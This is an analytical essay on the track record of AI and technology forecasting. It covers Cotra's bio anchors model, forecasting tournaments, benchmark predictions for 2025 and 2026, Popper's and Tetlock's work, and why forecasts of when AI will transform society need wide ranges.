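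Other groups expected the breakthrough sooner than 2054, but still too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median expert estimates of a 10% chance by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040 that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), but that question required the AI to operate independently and a journal to publish the proof. The September result might not count, because people directed the AI.

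The panel's median forecast of 2054 was far too late. But the panel gave the event a 10% chance, and one such event does not show that the panel's range was too narrow. The experts also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least even odds by 2030.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra published a model, known as biological anchors, that forecast when AI would be able to transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model has three steps:

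1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Cotra averaged several guesses, or anchors, based on biology, such as the computation done by a human brain or by all animal brains over the course of evolution.
2. Estimate how fast the computation available for training will grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation.
3. Find the year in which the available computation reaches the required amount.

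The median date was in the early 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, finds that much of the model has held up well but that its growth rate was far too low. The review compares the rates in Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with later estimates from Epoch AI. The 2.8 in the table follows from the other two figures in its column.

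| Growth each year | Assumed in the models | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the error about algorithms accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap. If AI needed a trillion times as much effective computation as it had in 2020, steady growth at the assumed rate would reach that level in about 2042, compared with about 2032 at Epoch AI's rate. When a reviewer put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

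Cotra had based the rate mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She then lowered it, partly because she thought progress would be slower on harder and less well-defined problems. Later research suggested that algorithms had instead improved faster on difficult tasks, where researchers had more left to discover. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Using the original 1.7 would have raised the combined rate to only about 4.7-fold, so most of the error would have remained.

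The model's range was probably also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised it for using single values for important quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If Cotra had entered a range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for that rate, the model would have given early dates a much higher chance, even with the same central estimate.

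*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that one number explains the error. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong too. Alexander thinks the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, leaving a plausible figure. The disagreement will be hard to settle until someone builds such a system.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested that social pressure may have determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if the figure for algorithms had been higher, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had used the only study of its kind that she could have relied on. The suggestion is hard to test, but it is a reason to ask modellers to publish their inputs before they calculate a date. The model's growth rate has turned out to be wrong, though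 it is still unknown when transformative AI will arrive.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate change. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

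Four of them were about AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
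| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. But many of the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

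Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

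The tournament's long-range AI forecasts cannot yet be scored. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports forecasts of when an AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median of nine AI experts was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. A system that passes between 2029 and 2034 would fall within the experts' range but outside the superforecasters'.

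Some of the long-range answers contradict each other. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second period includes the first, so the chance of such growth can't be lower. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people may have answered quickly. Even so, the contradiction suggests that superforecasters' skill on short-range questions does not ensure careful answers about the distant future.

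### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025 and 2026

A group that expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

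| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
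| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Plausible assumptions about particular benchmarks misled some forecasters. On Cybench, some reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. On SWE-bench Verified, where forecasts were too high, some expected scores to rise quickly towards the maximum, as they often do on other benchmarks.

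The forecasters' largest error in dollar terms was on revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would have given $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. However, the forecasters greatly overestimated how concerned the public would be about technology.

Respondents' median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge calibration, but the result contrasts with the good FrontierMath forecast.

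In August 2025, Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower, but the AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and AI reached 53% a year before that date. Most forecasters on the panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

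Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may also have been too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total output.

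Todd gives two reasons for the low benchmark forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is a case of trend damping. The faster trend continued. Todd also made an error much like exponential growth bias, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a sign of another two-point gain, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

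Todd scored the forecasts in October, although they were for December. By then, a forecast that was too low could already have been proved wrong, but many that were too high could not yet be judged. Scoring early doesn't explain misses as large as 94% against 32%, but it could exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated progress.

Correcting such an error can be hard. In March, Cotra raised her forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 from a median of 24 hours to more than 100. She pointed out that AI agents had already written a web browser and a compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months. But METR's November update, based on different tasks, described recent models as able to finish about a week's work. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of her original 20th-to-80th-percentile range and well below her revised guess. The January median was too low, but the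 March correction may have gone too far.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. It follows the course of events its authors considered most likely. If delays could be very long, the most likely year for an event may come well before the median forecast, which is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

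Todd considers the forecast one of the most accurate of the period. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, so a development that it placed two years after publication would take between 27 and 34 months. It underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But it expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and they did not reach even three hours until the following April.

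The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

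The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. If the estimate is right, the model's median was too low and its range was probably too narrow.

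The estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score. If the total speed-up was only 1.3 times (the low end of METR's interval) and AI accounted for the same share of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, and August's forecasts would look much more accurate.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other measures. Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but many of the methods use recent evidence from the same company, so they could share an error. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

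### How much the pattern proves

Since 2022, most scored forecasts of what AI can do have predicted slower progress than occurred. This is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in this period, but their misses were not all independent, because a better language model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading at the same time.

How badly the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament depends on whether its four AI outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. If the same advance produced all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The actual figure is somewhere between these, so the forecasts were poor, but less so than four separate failures would imply.

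The period is also short, and many of the 2025 and 2026 misses share a common cause, the acceleration that began around 2024. Anyone who failed to foresee it would have underestimated progress on almost every later question. A similar list of forecasts from the 1960s would have suggested that AI researchers always expect progress too soon. The errors in each period are better evidence about that period's circumstances than about a permanent human bias.

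The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Forecasters favour benchmarks because they are easy to score, and developers work hard to raise those scores. Progress with physical machines has often been slower, as the early forecasts for laundry and Brooks's scorecard for driverless cars show. People are also more likely to publish a review of their forecasts when the results surprise them. A fairer test would fix a broad set of questions in advance, including some about robots, workplaces and public opinion, and score each one only when it comes due.

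A forecaster who made the large misses in mathematics should still expect faster progress than before. It is harder to judge how much wider to make the range. When Alexander checked the researchers' 90% ranges, those from 2016 looked excellent and those from 2022 looked terrible. Forecasts on many questions can therefore look well calibrated on average until one advance makes many of them wrong together. Forecasters can allow for this by first estimating how much the pace of the whole field might change, and then adding the uncertainty about each benchmark.

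## How far ahead technology can be foreseen

Most AI forecasts that can already be scored looked only a few years ahead. Philosophers have asked whether people can, in principle, foresee technology ten or fifty years ahead, and researchers have checked how many old long-range forecasts came true.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of historical development and to foretell its next stage. He called such theories historicism, and believed he could refute them by logic alone. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument in five steps:

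1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. No scientific theory of historical development can therefore serve as a basis for prediction.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

If nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, Popper's argument against predicting politics should apply fully to technology, which depends on knowledge even more directly. Popper defended that premise briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who had worked out in 1957 how the internet would function would have made the discovery then, not predicted it. Popper accepted that this was not a proof, and he argued at greater length elsewhere that no predictor, human or machine,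 can predict its own future results. Roughly, a predictor would have to do next year's work to find out what it will conclude next year, and once it had done that work, the answer would no longer be a prediction.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. Similarly, a teacher could tell a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody knows the answers to questions they can't answer. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

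The objection is sound, but it does little to help long-range forecasters. Mises Wire accepts that people have repeatedly discovered things nobody anticipated and will probably go on doing so. But that expectation is based on experience, which differs between fields. Suppose discoveries big enough to overturn a forecast arrive at random, on average once every 20 years in one field and once a century in another. The table shows the chance that none arrives during the forecast period.

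| Forecast distance | One such discovery every 20 years | One every 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 78% | 95% |
| 10 years | 61% | 90% |
| 25 years | 29% | 78% |
| 50 years | 8% | 61% |

Popper's argument is compatible with both columns. It gives forecasters a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show how far ahead they can predict.

### Predicting the pace without the content

A forecaster may be able to predict that a discovery will come, or how fast a field will advance, without knowing what anyone will discover. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. Popper said his argument still allowed predictions that certain developments would follow under certain conditions, and ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

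Farmer and Lafond's cost-curve tests show that the effects of new knowledge can sometimes be predicted without predicting the knowledge itself. Their method used no information about which inventions would make solar modules or transistors cheaper, but its forecast ranges for costs were informative years ahead. One likely reason is that many small improvements average out. If progress is the sum of 100 independent advances of equal expected size, each uncertain by 50%, the total is uncertain by only 5%, compared with 50% if it depends on a single breakthrough.

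Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala drew a similar distinction in 2012, quoted in the essay *Overconfident Pessimism*. They contrasted "grind", such as the work of thousands of engineers behind Moore's law, with "insight", whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when that would happen. AI researchers who did predict a date for an achievement of that kind were wrong by almost three decades. The boundary between grind and insight can move, though. When a company can set 10,000 AI agents to work on one mathematical problem, finding an insight may come to depend more on how much computing power the company uses.

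Even when the pace of a technology's progress is predictable, much else about its future is not. People can extrapolate only the quantities they have thought to measure. In 1900 someone could have extrapolated the falling cost of arithmetic, but nobody could have asked how many components would fit on a chip, because chips did not exist. A forecaster in 1970 who correctly predicted the price of computing in 2010 would still not have known that people would use computers to share photographs with strangers.

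### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also react to forecasts. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle's prophecy that helped to fulfil itself. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he recalls thinking that this effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences, until he noticed that expectations also help to bring about results in biology.

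A technology forecast can help make itself true, as Moore's law did when chipmakers turned it into a shared plan. It can also provoke someone to prove it wrong. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". By Leo Szilard's later account, a newspaper report of the speech irritated him, and he began thinking about the problem and soon had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

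It might seem that nobody could publish an accurate forecast if people always react to it. Herbert Simon, whose prediction about computer chess came true thirty years late, showed in 1954 that this isn't so. Suppose an agency forecasts the share of hospitals that will own a surgical robot in five years. When the forecast is high, hospitals expect prices to fall and put off buying, so that:

actual share = 60% − half of the published share

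If the agency publishes a forecast of 60%, the result is 30%, but if it publishes 40%, the result is also 40%. Simon was writing about elections, but his proof applies whenever the outcome responds to the published figure without sudden jumps. In any such case, at least one forecast will still be right after people have reacted to it.

The agency can work out that figure only if it knows how hospitals will react, and over twenty years it would also have to know how their managers, budgets and laws will change. Reactions also make forecasts harder to judge. If companies respond to a warning of a shortage by building enough factories to prevent it, the warning will look mistaken, although it may have been right about what would otherwise have happened.

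Some forecasters want to change the outcome. Harford cites Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power. She points out that the only sure way to know where a person will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A large company that forecasts demand for its own product has some of this power, so an accurate forecast is better evidence of its ability to carry out a plan than of its foresight.

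### Why old forecasts teach so little

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much it could rely on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that had scored many such forecasts and concluded that little could be learned from those studies.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Another was for a central store of data "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the date this forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. To score a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, researchers had to use two sources that disagreed, one of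 which counted from age 15.

Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, so nobody can judge their calibration.

Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a forecast was difficult. In 1972 someone predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% too high. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecaster overestimated the rise by about a quarter. Two simple rules give a more informative comparison. Assuming no change would have given an answer 43 parts per million too low, and extending the earlier rise of about one part per million a year would have given one 15 too low. The forecast was 10 too high, so it was better than either rule, though not by much. Few collections of old forecasts allow this comparison, because most of their predictions are about events and have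 no earlier data to extend.

Forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check their forecasts. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it scored every statement as a prediction that something would first happen around a given year, which produced odd results. He advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

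These problems leave the accuracy of long-range forecasts largely unknown, but they don't show that it was low. People who say such forecasts always fail rely on selected examples, as do people who point to a few that look prophetic.

### Scoring the futurists

A few researchers have checked old predictions against what happened. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. They were right about pocket telephones but wrong about programmed dreams. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time.

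| Field | Share of innovations that arrived by 2000 |
|---|---|
| Computers and communications | about 80% |
| Every other field | less than 50% |

If "very likely" means a chance of around 90%, Kahn and Wiener were much too confident overall but only slightly so about computers. Albright attributed the difference to decades of falling costs and rising capability in electronics. This fits the cost-curve tests, in which an established trend was a good guide. However, most of the successful computing predictions depended on cheap chips, so many would have failed together if progress in chips had stalled in 1975.

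Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by three science-fiction writers at the request of the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, a little under half of Isaac Asimov's and Arthur C. Clarke's predictions came true, and about a quarter of Robert Heinlein's. In 2022 Karnofsky judged this a respectable record for futurists who were looking decades ahead, often without trying very hard to be accurate.

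Later that year the software engineer Dan Luu scored the predictions of a group of well-known futurists and found that most had an accuracy of about 10% or less. Luu put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%, while Kurzweil had put his own at 86% for predictions about 2009. The two figures may cover different predictions, but the gap is far too large to come from a few borderline cases.

Scorers can get very different results from the same book. Suppose it makes 100 predictions, of which 20 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 50 are too vague to settle. A scorer who leaves out the vague ones will report that 40% came true, one who counts them as right will report 70%, and one who counts them as wrong will report 20%. Luu thought Arb scored vague predictions much too generously. The two reviews also covered different people, and some futurists make far bolder claims than others.

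Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether long-range forecasting was so hopeless that serious people should not attempt it, and a hit rate near half on hard questions is enough to reject that. Luu asked whether the methods of famous futurists were worth copying, and found that people with detailed knowledge of a field did much better than those who applied one grand idea to everything. Both conclusions can be right, but neither scorer could measure skill, because neither had stated probabilities or a baseline to work with.

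### Tetlock's studies

Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by designing the questions himself. According to Harford, he had noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what their expertise was worth. Over almost two decades he collected probability forecasts from 284 people who made a living by analysing politics and economics. A typical question was whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The possible answers covered every outcome without overlapping, so Tetlock knew how well random guessing would do.

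Tetlock reported in 2005 that the experts he studied did only slightly better than guessing, and that simple rules that extended the recent past did better than most of them. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who relied on one big theory.

The study is also the usual source for the claim that nobody can see more than five years ahead. Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of the experts' predictions "declined toward chance five years out", but it had not reached chance by then, and Muehlhauser found that the drop was smaller than he had assumed. Tetlock's "long-term" forecasts mostly covered three to five years, because very few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005.

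In 2023, Tetlock and several colleagues published results for some of the longer forecasts. They chose forecasts about things that change slowly, such as national borders and the number of countries with nuclear weapons, over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Forecasts about borders also lost accuracy faster as they reached further ahead. How far ahead people can forecast therefore depends on the subject, and a single limit of five years is too simple.

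Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, identified the superforecasters. It began in 2011 as an entry in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and most of the questions closed within one to six months. Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, reproduced a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports that shows how often forecasters put more than a 50% chance on the right answer. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

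Muehlhauser observed that this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly as they forecast further ahead. But using that trend to judge ten-year forecasts means extending it to nearly ten times the period the data cover. The project showed that some people are reliably better than others at forecasting events within about a year. It did not test whether the same people can foresee technology in 2050, and they did poorly on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, which covered only about the next three years.

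### Wright, Fermi and the use of anecdotes

People often use a story about the Wright brothers as evidence that even inventors can't foresee their own inventions. In it, Wilbur tells Orville in 1901 that people will not fly for fifty years, and the brothers fly two years later. *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes a 1908 speech in which Wilbur said the experience had made him distrust himself ever since.

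Wilbur Wright did give the speech, but he was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and accounts of the remark differ. In later court testimony, he put it as "not within our lifetime". Orville's authorised biographer gave the figure as a thousand years. Every version is very pessimistic, so Wilbur probably was too, but "fifty years" can't be scored as a recorded forecast. He also made the remark at a low point, when the brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. Within months they had built a wind tunnel and found out why, so a forecast he made that winter might have been very different.

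In 1939, three years before he built the first nuclear reactor, Enrico Fermi reportedly doubted that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Leo Szilard recalled long afterwards that when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about it, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. Some people add that Fermi later thought nuclear power was fifty years away, but the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to spread that version, admitted he had lost the source.

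If Szilard remembered correctly, Fermi's forecast may still have been reasonable. Physicists had discovered fission only weeks earlier, and nobody had yet shown that splitting a uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split more. Fermi also went on to do the experiments that would settle the question, which is a sensible response to a 10% chance of something so important.

If Wright was as pessimistic as he remembered, someone can be working on a breakthrough, understand the problem as well as anyone alive and still be wrong about whether it is near. So an expert's statement that something is fifty years away doesn't prove that it won't happen soon. But a list of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail. If experts made a thousand pessimistic predictions and fifty failed, a writer could pick the twenty most embarrassing, and the list would look much the same if five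 hundred had failed.

In the comments on *Overconfident Pessimism*, one reader asked how anyone could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Another pointed out that five years before the first Moon landing, it looked only a few years away. A third mentioned that there are still no economical flying cars. The author then withdrew a claim that certain scientists were overconfident, but still argued that people contradict themselves if they say both that nobody can predict technology and that a particular machine is certainly more than fifty years away. This narrower claim does not depend on counting successful and failed predictions.

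### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as skilled people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer detect a difference in accuracy between superforecasters and several systems. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

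Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they update their answers. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the odds on prediction markets. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

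The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professionals and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the teams were equally good.

| Period | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
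| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions, so it doesn't show that the professionals were better. Still, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the ten best bots.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* why that view changed. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, and cautions that the systems' recent tournament successes were not strict head-to-head tests.

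All this evidence comes from short-range forecasts. Systems appear in ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after they submit forecasts, and in a preliminary one after about ten days. Speed and thorough research help most when the answer depends on facts that are already available, and fewer such facts exist for a question about 2046.

Forecasters have misjudged AI progress even at short range. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September. Alexander adds that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Long-range technology forecasts usually depend on many such conditions.

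Simulated worlds let researchers test long-range forecasts without waiting for real events. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes a test in which 28 AI models gave probability ranges for quantities such as a simulated state's treasury, territory and population. Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index tended to forecast better at the shortest range (rank correlation 0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). The confidence interval for the second figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the reversal could be very slight, and a simulated state is very different from real technology. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system that wins short-range forecasting tournaments will also forecast distant events best.

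Researchers could also hindcast, by asking a model about events that have already happened, but a model trained on recent text may simply reproduce an answer from its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims that AI beats superforecasters when they rest on such tests, because many of the researchers admit to such leaks. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by training each model only on text from before a fixed date. They describe the accuracy of such a model as a conservative lower bound.

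With enough old material, researchers could train a model only on text from 2000 or earlier and ask it about the technology of 2020. They would still have to write the questions without hindsight. Someone writing in 2026 knows that smartphones mattered and would ask about them, whereas a forecaster in 2000 would first have had to think of the question. To avoid giving the model this hint, researchers could use only questions that people had written by 2000, including those about technologies that never arrived.

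## What humility about long-range AI forecasts requires

Nobody has a scored record of predicting, decades ahead, when a technology will transform society. Governments, companies and individuals still have to decide how soon to prepare for AI to do so. Being humble about the date means spreading probability over as wide a range of years as the evidence leaves open, and planning for the whole range. Uncertainty about the date is not a reason to expect that AI will change society only slightly or slowly.

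### An argument for wide ranges

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A forecaster's range should be as wide as the errors in comparable forecasts have been.
2. Errors in technology forecasts grow with forecast distance, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.
3. Forecasts of when AI will transform society have extra sources of error, because growth rates can change and high test scores may not bring equally large effects.
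4. Well-informed people disagree about the date by decades, and no group has a long enough record to deserve nearly all the trust.
5. A forecast of the date should therefore cover a wide range, with room for both earlier and later arrival than the forecaster first thought.

The premise about disagreement is the easiest to dispute. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts two people who know the field well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone who predicts a narrow range of dates has to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree are seeing more clearly, although they are about half the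 time.

A critic could reply that forecasters who expected fast progress deserve more weight because they have done better than superforecasters on recent AI questions. Giving them more weight would move the middle of a combined forecast earlier. But those questions covered only the next year or two. Ord also notes that over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for human-level AI fell from about 50 years away to about 5. A group that revises its view that much has probably been too sure of it.

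### When trend lines beat caution

Simple trend lines have been more accurate than cautious judgement on several recent AI measures, including FrontierMath. This is a good reason to centre a forecast on the trend, but not to narrow its range, because the trend lines have been wrong too. METR's long-run trend for the time horizon was too low by roughly a factor of two in 2026, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

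To get a date from a trend, a forecaster also has to decide how capable AI must be to transform society. Suppose one person thinks AI would have to complete tasks that take a human a month of work, about 170 hours, and another thinks the tasks would have to take ten years, about 20,000 hours. The two thresholds are about seven doublings apart. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI will reach the second threshold a little over two years after the first. If it doubles every seven months, the gap will be about four years.

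If a fast trend holds, a large disagreement about the threshold hardly changes the predicted date. Most of the probability of late arrival must therefore come from the chance that the trend slows or that high scores don't carry over to real work. Someone with strong evidence against both possibilities could reasonably give a much narrower range.

### Widening without postponing

People often treat "nobody knows when" as a reason to expect something later. A worked example shows why that doesn't follow. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and it suits waiting times because an event can't happen before now but can happen very late. If the median wait is 10 years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is:

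Φ(ln(*t*/10)/*σ*)

Here *σ* is the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For three years, ln(0.3) is about −1.20. Dividing that by a spread of 0.5 gives −2.41, and about 1% of the curve lies below that value. Dividing by a spread of 1.0 leaves it at −1.20, and about 11% of the curve lies below that.

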